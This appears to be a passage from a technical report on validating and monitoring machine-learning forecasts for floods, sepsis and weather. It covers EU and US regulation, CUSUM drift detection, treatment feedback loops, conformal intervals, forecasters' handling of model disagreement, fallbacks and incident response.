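Wisakanto and colleagues face a harder version of this problem in adapting probabilistic risk assessment to general-purpose AI. Such systems may fail in ways that have never happened before, so there is often no record to calculate a probability from. In their method, assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as factors of ten, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. Assessors also trace the path between a feature of the system and the eventual harm in both directions, so that they don't consider only the dangers people usually mention.

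A flood model does not need all of this, because it does one fixed task and has a record of ordinary errors. But bands suit its rarest errors well. If experts expect between 0.1 and 1 unprecedented floods, the learned model is cheaper across the whole band, and a more precise estimate would not change the choice. If they expect between 1 and 10, the band includes the break-even point, so the agency has a reason to study rare floods further or to use both systems together.

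### What EU and US law require

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, the Act includes in this class AI in regulated products that need an outside safety assessment. Software that forecasts sepsis to guide treatment would normally qualify, because EU medical-device law requires such an assessment for most software of this kind. The Act also lists specific high-risk uses, including the triage of emergency patients and safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. General weather forecasting is not on the list, but a machine-learning component that protects a water supply could be covered.

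Before a high-risk system is sold, the EU AI Act requires its supplier to assess its risks and test it against measures and probability thresholds set in advance. The supplier must also use relevant and sufficiently representative data, document the system's accuracy and robustness, and design it so that people can oversee it. After the sale, the supplier must monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents. The Act sets no maximum miss rate and does not require formal proofs. Because the supplier chooses the thresholds, a buyer still needs to check that they reflect the harm a miss would cause where the system will be used.

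These duties do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Medical-device law continues to apply in the meantime.

In the United States, the main federal requirements for a sepsis model come from medical device law, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some software that advises health professionals. One condition is that they can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. This condition is hard to meet with an opaque model. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. The FDA issued a more permissive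 version in January 2026, so the 2022 example may not determine how it would treat a new product.

If the software is a device, its maker usually has to show that it is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. Products with no such predecessor can go through the De Novo route, which the FDA used in 2024 to authorise Sepsis ImmunoScore, a tool that estimates sepsis risk. After a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to. Device law does not cover weather models, so a weather service largely decides for itself what evidence it needs before putting one into operation.

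## Monitoring the model in use

Tests and proofs completed before a model is used apply to the model, its data and its surroundings as they were at the time. Later, a laboratory may replace an instrument, a hospital may admit different patients, or a weather centre may upgrade the system that produces its initial conditions, as ECMWF did in 2026. The people running the model can look for the effects of such changes in its inputs, the mix of cases, its agreement with a second model and the outcomes. They can spot a faulty input before the forecast goes out, but they learn that the model missed an event only after the harm has occurred. The early signals are weaker evidence of error because an odd input or an unusual patient doesn't always lead to a wrong forecast.

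### Faulty inputs

The quickest checks run on each input before it reaches the model. A program tests whether a value has arrived, how old it is, whether it is physically possible and whether it has stopped changing. A patient's temperature of 101 in a Celsius field fails at once, and the program reports the field, the ward and the time. This usually locates the fault more precisely than later signals do.

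These checks miss errors that look plausible. A thermometer that reads half a degree low still gives plausible values, and staff would need a second thermometer to find the fault. Other software can hide missing data before the check runs. If the record system replaces a missing blood count with the average, the model receives data that makes a sick patient appear healthier, so the check has to use the raw record.

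A check can also reject a correct reading. Limits based on past data will exclude the first temperature above the old record, on the day when a heat forecast matters most. Sending such a reading to a person is safer than deleting it.

Instruments may also fail because of the event they are meant to measure. Down To Earth's opinion column *The sky we stopped watching* (2026) reports that a flood in Nepal's Trishuli valley destroyed four monitoring stations in August 2026. The last gauge standing recorded 6.57 metres, below its alarm threshold of 7.3 metres, and did not account for how fast the water was rising. When several gauges along one river stop reporting, that is evidence of a flood, and a program that treats missing readings only as a maintenance problem would overlook it.

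### Changes in the mix of cases

The cases can change even when every input is correct. One way to detect such a distribution shift is to train a second model to tell recent cases from those in the training data. If its AUROC is near 0.5, it can't tell them apart. An AUROC of 0.8 means the cases have changed, and the inputs the second model relies on most are the first to examine.

This method can find changes that a check of one input at a time would miss. For example, a pump motor's two temperature sensors may have always agreed in the training data but now often disagree, while each sensor's readings keep the same average and spread. Only a comparison that uses both readings together will show this change.

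The test compares inputs and doesn't need outcomes, so it can give a result within days, but the difference it finds may not matter. With 100,000 patients in each period, a difference in average age of one hundredth of a standard deviation is statistically significant but would hardly affect the forecasts. The test can also miss a change that does matter, which is more dangerous. If a new infection makes sepsis more common among patients with the same medical test results as before, the inputs look normal while the forecasts become too low.

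Once a hospital knows its patients' outcomes, it can calculate how much of a change in the error rate comes from a change in the mix of patients. Suppose the model raises false alarms for 30% of patients over 69 without sepsis and 5% of younger ones. If the older group grows from 24% to 36% of the patients without sepsis, the overall false-alarm rate rises from 11% to 14%, even though the rate within each group stays the same. The change in mix would fully explain a recorded rate of 14%, but if the hospital records 20%, it has to look for another cause within the age groups.

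### Disagreement with a second model

Staff can compare two models' forecasts as soon as both have run. If one gives 31°C for Tuesday and the other gives 38°C, at least one of them will be wrong by 3.5°C or more, though the gap doesn't show which.

Comparing two systems is more informative if they differ in only one known respect. A weather service could make the swap experiments a routine check by running the same network every day from two centres' initial conditions. A large gap between the two forecasts would then point to the initial conditions. Hospitals can do something similar with an older model. In the study by Wong and colleagues, version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model kept calculating scores in the background after version 2 took over the alarms. A fault in an input that only one version uses would change the gap between their scores.

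Agreement between forecasts can make them seem more reliable than they are. Models trained on ERA5 can share its errors, and several runs of one learned model can agree because the model does not amplify the small differences between them. According to the BBC, an error of only 0.01°C in the initial observations can lead to a drastically different forecast. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) found that learned weather models lack this "butterfly effect" and attributed this to training data too coarse to include the small, fast motions that make errors grow rapidly.

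Finer data made the learned models behave more like the atmosphere but forecast less accurately. Their lack of sensitivity to small differences in starting conditions may therefore partly explain their accuracy, but it makes their reruns a poor guide to uncertainty. Fifty runs from nearly identical starting points may agree even when the real weather could develop in several different ways.

### Outcomes and the cumulative sum

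Outcomes are the most direct evidence that forecasts are wrong, but they arrive later than other evidence. A weather service knows Tuesday's temperature by Tuesday night, while a hospital that forecasts readmission within 30 days may wait a month to learn whether each forecast was right. Checking the results repeatedly also produces false alarms about the model. If staff test a faultless model every week at the 5% significance level, it will fail two or three times a year on average.

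A sequential test allows for these repeated looks. A common one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small discrepancies until they become convincing:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the number of events in week t minus the number the forecasts implied, divided by the standard deviation expected from chance. The allowance k, often 0.5, keeps ordinary variation from building up in the sum. The sum starts at zero and can't go negative. Staff investigate when it exceeds a limit h.

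If 100 patients a week receive a forecast of 18%, the expected number of sepsis cases each week is 18, with a standard deviation of 3.84. If the counts over five weeks are 23, 21, 25, 20 and 27, the sum after each week is 0.80, 1.08, 2.40, 2.42 and 4.27. With a limit of 4, the test gives an alarm in the fifth week, although no single week was more than 2.4 standard deviations above expectation.

Raising the limit reduces false alarms but delays detection. The table gives average times for k = 0.5, assuming the weekly discrepancies are independent and normally distributed. The fault in the last column raises the expected count by one standard deviation, from 18 to about 22.

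| Limit h | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 weeks | 6.4 weeks |
| 4 | 335 weeks | 8.4 weeks |
| 5 | 930 weeks | 10.4 weeks |

Raising the limit from 4 to 5 nearly triples the time between false alarms but delays detection by two weeks. In those two weeks, about eight more patients develop sepsis than the forecasts implied. A hospital should choose a low limit if investigating an alarm takes little work and late detection would do serious harm.

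The sum also gives a rough date for the start of the problem. In the example, it was last at zero just before the first of the five weeks, so staff can look up what the hospital changed around then, though the sum doesn't show which change was responsible.

This version detects only forecasts that are too low, so the hospital needs a second sum to detect those that are too high. Both sums can miss errors that cancel out, such as forecasts that have become too low for the elderly and too high for the young. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, considered three standards for a model that forecasts readmission. The loosest requires the average predictive values to stay above set levels. A stricter one requires this in each of several chosen groups, and the strictest allows no group at all to have forecasts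 that are too extreme.

The strictest standard is the most sensitive to change. Its alarms are the hardest to interpret, because one very small group may have caused the alarm, or the model may have been badly calibrated for that group from the start. Monitoring the AUROC is easier to explain but slow to reveal a fault.

In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) applied a form of CUSUM to a model that forecasts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The test gave an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when they left the model unchanged, but the model stayed well calibrated when they retrained it continually. The timing of the alarm suggests a link to the pandemic, but hospitals changed many things at once during that period.

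### When acting on a forecast changes the record

Hospitals use sepsis forecasts to prevent the deterioration they predict, and each success distorts the record of the model's accuracy. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without early treatment. The model flags 80 of them, and treatment prevents deterioration in 40 of those 80. The record then contains 60 patients who deteriorated, of whom the model flagged 40. Its measured sensitivity, the share of these patients it flagged, is 67% instead of 80%, and 40 correct alarms look false.

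If the model also flags 120 patients who would have been fine, 40% of its 200 alarms are correct but only 20% appear correct. The model looks worse as treatment becomes more effective. If treatment saved all 80 correctly flagged patients, the measured sensitivity would be zero.

Doctors may also save patients whom the model missed. If they save 10 of the other 20, the record contains 50 events, of which the model flagged 40. The measured sensitivity is 80% again, but only because two distortions happen to cancel. The 2023 study by Feng and colleagues lists further distortions. Staff may consult the model only for difficult cases, or a high forecast may make emergency doctors more willing to readmit a patient, which makes the forecast more likely to come true.

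The effect isn't always large. At the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues, sepsis rates stayed in line with past rates after version 2 took over the alarms, so the new alarms probably didn't prevent many more cases than the old ones. This doesn't show how either model compares with having no alarms, because version 1 had already been raising them.

#### What retraining does

Retraining on such a record builds the distortion into the model. The 200 flagged patients had a 40% risk without early treatment, but the record shows events in only 20% of them. A model trained on that record will forecast about 20% for similar patients. If the alarm threshold is 25%, the alarms stop, doctors no longer treat these patients early, and about 80 of the next 200 deteriorate. The pneumonia models made the same kind of error with asthma, and in both cases testing on held-out patients from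 the same record would not reveal it.

#### Remedies

A simple remedy is to monitor only untreated patients, whose outcomes treatment has not altered. But most of them have low forecasts, so the model's overall miss rate or AUROC among them is a poor guide to its performance on patients in general. The 2022 study by Feng and colleagues shows that the method can still work if the hospital compares patients with the same forecast and if one of two conditions also holds.

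The first condition is that, among patients with the same forecast and recorded facts, the decision to treat is unrelated to who would deteriorate without treatment. The second allows doctors to select sicker patients for treatment for unrecorded reasons, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. For example, untreated patients with a forecast of 40% might deteriorate only 25% of the time because doctors treat those who look worst. If that rate later rises to 35% and the bias has not changed, the underlying risk has also risen by 10 percentage points.

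The second condition can fail as doctors come to trust a model. Feng and colleagues cite TREWS, a sepsis warning system, where doctors' willingness to respond to its alerts depended on their previous experience with it. If doctors eventually treat almost everyone the model flags, too few untreated patients remain to reveal a fault quickly.

Statisticians can also give more weight to the untreated patients who resemble treated ones. If 10 of 100 similar patients go untreated, each of the 10 counts ten times. This requires a good estimate of each patient's chance of treatment, and a few patients with very large weights can dominate the result.

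Random assignment gives the clearest evidence. A hospital could reasonably randomise follow-up appointments for patients at risk of readmission, but it could not withhold antibiotics from patients who probably have sepsis. It might still randomise alarms for patients near the alarm threshold, where the benefit is doubtful.

The hospital should record who received treatment and when, so that a retrained model can estimate the risk with and without it. Those estimates still depend on having comparable treated and untreated patients. The 2022 study adds that developers should not use the same cases to update a model and to monitor it, because past outcomes would then influence the forecasts being tested.

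### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to give each new forecast a margin of error. It works with any model, including opaque ones. An agency could take 99 past forecasts of a river's height, none of them from the training data, and sort their absolute errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 0.6 metres and the model now forecasts 4.0 metres, the 90% interval runs from 3.4 to 4.6 metres.

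If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and when it is, the interval contains the true height. With n past cases and a desired coverage of 1 − α, the margin is the kth smallest past error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

That 90% is an average over all cases. Suppose flash floods make up a tenth of the cases, and the intervals contain the true height in 50% of them and in 94.4% of the rest. Overall coverage is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 94.4% ≈ 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the intervals fail in half of the flash floods. The problem is worse with a rare yes-or-no event. If 3% of patients develop sepsis, a method that always predicts "no sepsis" is right 97% of the time but misses every patient who does.

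The agency can calculate a separate margin for flash floods, with 90% coverage, if it has at least nine past examples. With exactly nine, the margin is the largest past error. The guarantee then holds for flash floods as a group, but coverage may still be much lower on some rivers than on others. Without further assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual case and keep its intervals narrow enough to be useful.

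A distribution shift can invalidate the guarantee, so the agency should also monitor coverage. About 10 of the next 100 observed heights should fall outside their intervals. If 25 do, the new cases probably differ from the old ones. Some versions of the method widen the intervals after each failure, which keeps long-run coverage near 90%, but the failures can still cluster in one disastrous week.

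### How forecasters handle disagreement

Weather forecasters see learned and physics models disagree every day. In a report for Public Source, a Pittsburgh newsroom, Oliver Morrison describes how a learned model called Nadocast gave a 3–5% chance of tornadoes southwest of the city two days ahead in May 2024. That was hundreds of times the usual risk, and it seemed to be rising. Matthew Kramar, science and operations officer at the US National Weather Service's Pittsburgh office, and his colleagues examined the underlying weather data, saw nothing worrying and doubted the model.

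Three tornadoes followed on 11 May. A week later, Nadocast again gave a small chance of tornadoes, and six followed. Kramar said that, in hindsight, the office probably should have issued some kind of alert.

Nadocast consists of gradient-boosted decision trees with more than 10,000 inputs from ensembles of physics models, so its warning was probably based on much the same kind of data the forecasters were examining. They could have looked in those data for patterns they didn't usually treat as dangerous.

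The two cases don't show that Nadocast's probabilities were right. A tornado should follow only about one in 20 to 33 forecasts of 3–5%, and people rarely look back at the days without one. To test the model, the office would have to count every such forecast, whether or not a tornado followed. But the forecasters could not justify ignoring a 4% chance of a tornado just because one probably wouldn't occur.

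Kramar now finishes his own analysis before he looks at the learned forecasts. If they match his analysis, he feels more confident, and if they don't, he asks himself why. This order helps because a forecaster who saw the model's forecast first might look mainly for evidence that supported it. Kramar said the office was prepared when the atmosphere later looked much as it had in May 2024.

A correct regional warning can still leave people with a difficult local decision. On 6 June, a singer cancelled a stadium concert in Pittsburgh because of the threat of severe weather. Six tornadoes touched down that day, but south of the city and hours before the concert was due to start. The meteorologist Paul Markowski told Morrison that about 80% of tornado warnings are false alarms for the people who receive them.

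At the US National Hurricane Center, specialists choose and blend models for each storm. Its operations chief, Dan Brown, says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. Blending models reduces errors that point in opposite directions. In 2026 the centre added Google DeepMind's model to some of the combined forecasts it uses as guidance, so a forecaster who compares DeepMind's model with one of those forecasts is partly comparing the model with itself.

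The UK Met Office also compares models from several centres. According to its *What do meteorologists do?*, forecasters are more confident when the models agree, and they may express their uncertainty as probabilities. Using probabilities would have been a sensible response to Nadocast. Averaging its 4% chance with a forecaster's estimate of almost zero gives about 2%, which is still far above the usual risk.

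The Met Office still bases its forecasts and severe weather warnings on physics-based models, according to its *Exploring future forecasting*. It is testing Google's WeatherNext 3 experimentally and relies on its meteorologists to "resolve model divergence". Its chief AI officer says in its *‘AI enables collaboration at a deeper level’* that learned forecasts must be verified before operational use. According to its *How will AI weather forecasts make maximum impacts for users?*, staff are also training in data science and AI to assess the outputs and biases of new systems.

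These accounts describe what forecasters do, but they don't measure how often human judgement improves on the models. An office could find out by recording each override, with the reason, before the outcome is known. It could then score the original and changed forecasts on the same cases, including days when no event occurred.

### Fallbacks

When staff stop trusting a model, they need something to use instead. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) examines how a machine could switch to a fallback automatically. In one simulation, an aircraft taxis along a runway and must stay within 5 metres of the centreline. A neural network steers the aircraft, using camera images to estimate its position.

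A separate monitor forecasts the aircraft's safety margin from the network's recent outputs, past margins and the conditions. It doesn't need access to the network's weights. It forecasts a range of possible distances from the centreline and acts on the cautious end. If the most likely distance is 4 metres but the cautious estimate is 5.3 metres, it gives a warning, and the aircraft can stop or switch to a simpler system.

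The monitor has to warn early enough for the switch to work. The most accurate monitors that Sharifi and colleagues tested were also neural networks, so the monitor can fail too. Its inputs include the aircraft's actual distance from the centreline, which satellite positioning can supply, so it doesn't rely on the camera alone.

A hospital's fallback might be a simpler risk score and more frequent checks by nurses. The hospital has to tell staff when it switches off the model's alarms, because they could otherwise mistake the silence for low risk. Staff also need to practise with the fallback, or they may forget how to use it.

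#### Why a physics model is an imperfect backup

If a learned weather model and its physics-based backup start from the same estimate of the atmosphere, an error in that estimate affects both forecasts, even though the models calculate them in completely different ways. *WP-MIP* (2026), a comparison of physics, learned and hybrid weather models, shows how much the starting estimate matters. All the other centres' physics models improved when they started from ECMWF's initial conditions, and the errors of the German weather service's model became indistinguishable from those of ECMWF's own model.

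Suppose a learned model and its physics backup each fail on 10% of days. If their failures were independent, both would fail on the same day 1% of the time. But if bad initial conditions make both fail on 6% of days, and each fails on another 4% for separate reasons, both fail on about 6.2% of days. The backup then fails on about 62% of the days when the learned model fails. The pumping station had the same problem when debris in the shared intake disabled both pumps.

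Starting the backup from a different estimate helps less than it might seem. Gupta and colleagues point out that ERA5 and the initial conditions for HRES use the same observations and similar software. So the difference between them probably understates the error in ERA5. A second centre's estimate is more independent, though the two centres may share satellites and other instruments.

Hybrid systems further reduce the backup's independence from the learned model. WP-MIP included British and Canadian physics models that a learned forecast pulls towards its own large-scale pattern. This made them about as accurate as ECMWF's physics model, but it also means that mistakes in the learned forecast can enter the backup. Forecasters can check both systems against radar, river gauges and weather stations for the next few hours, but not for forecasts several days ahead.

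### What to do after a suspected failure

Suppose the hospital in the CUSUM example receives its alarm in the fifth week. Its staff could proceed as follows.

1. Preserve the inputs and the model version. The staff save every input exactly as the model received it, with the time, the threshold, the settings and any action taken. Hospital records change afterwards, and a blood count that arrived two hours after a forecast could look as if the model had used it. A weather service also needs the initial conditions and the random seeds of its ensemble.

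2. Replay the forecasts. The staff run the saved version on the saved inputs. If the results differ from the original forecasts by more than rounding, the saved version or inputs are not the ones that produced those forecasts, or something in the surrounding software has changed. In this case they match, so the staff turn to the inputs, the outcomes and the model.

3. Compare one thing at a time. The staff check the outcome labels and the mix of patients, then compare the inputs with independent records. They find that the laboratory began using a new lactate analyser in the first week, and the laboratory's own tests show that it reads too low. With corrected values, the forecasts imply 112 cases over the five weeks instead of 90. The hospital recorded 116, which is close enough for chance to explain the difference. The staff should choose their scores and reference data before making such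 comparisons, since Biegert and colleagues found that these choices can reverse a ranking.

4. Restrict use. If patients may be in danger, this step should begin as soon as the alarm sounds. The hospital can use its fallback for everyone at first, then limit it to patients with results from the new analyser once the comparison supports that. Staff need to know which patients the model no longer covers.

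5. Repair the part that the comparison identified. Here the laboratory recalibrates the analyser or the software converts its readings, and the model stays as it is. Retraining on five weeks of faulty values could lower the quality of forecasts for patients tested on the old analyser. If the fault had been in the model, the developers would have had to retrain it and treat the result as a new model.

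6. Retest before restoring the alarms. The staff first replay the saved cases, including patients without sepsis, to see how many false alarms the repair adds. They then run the repaired system silently on new patients and check the groups that had no problem before. If the results are good, they switch the alarms back on, keep the old version in case they need to return to it, and start a new cumulative sum at zero.
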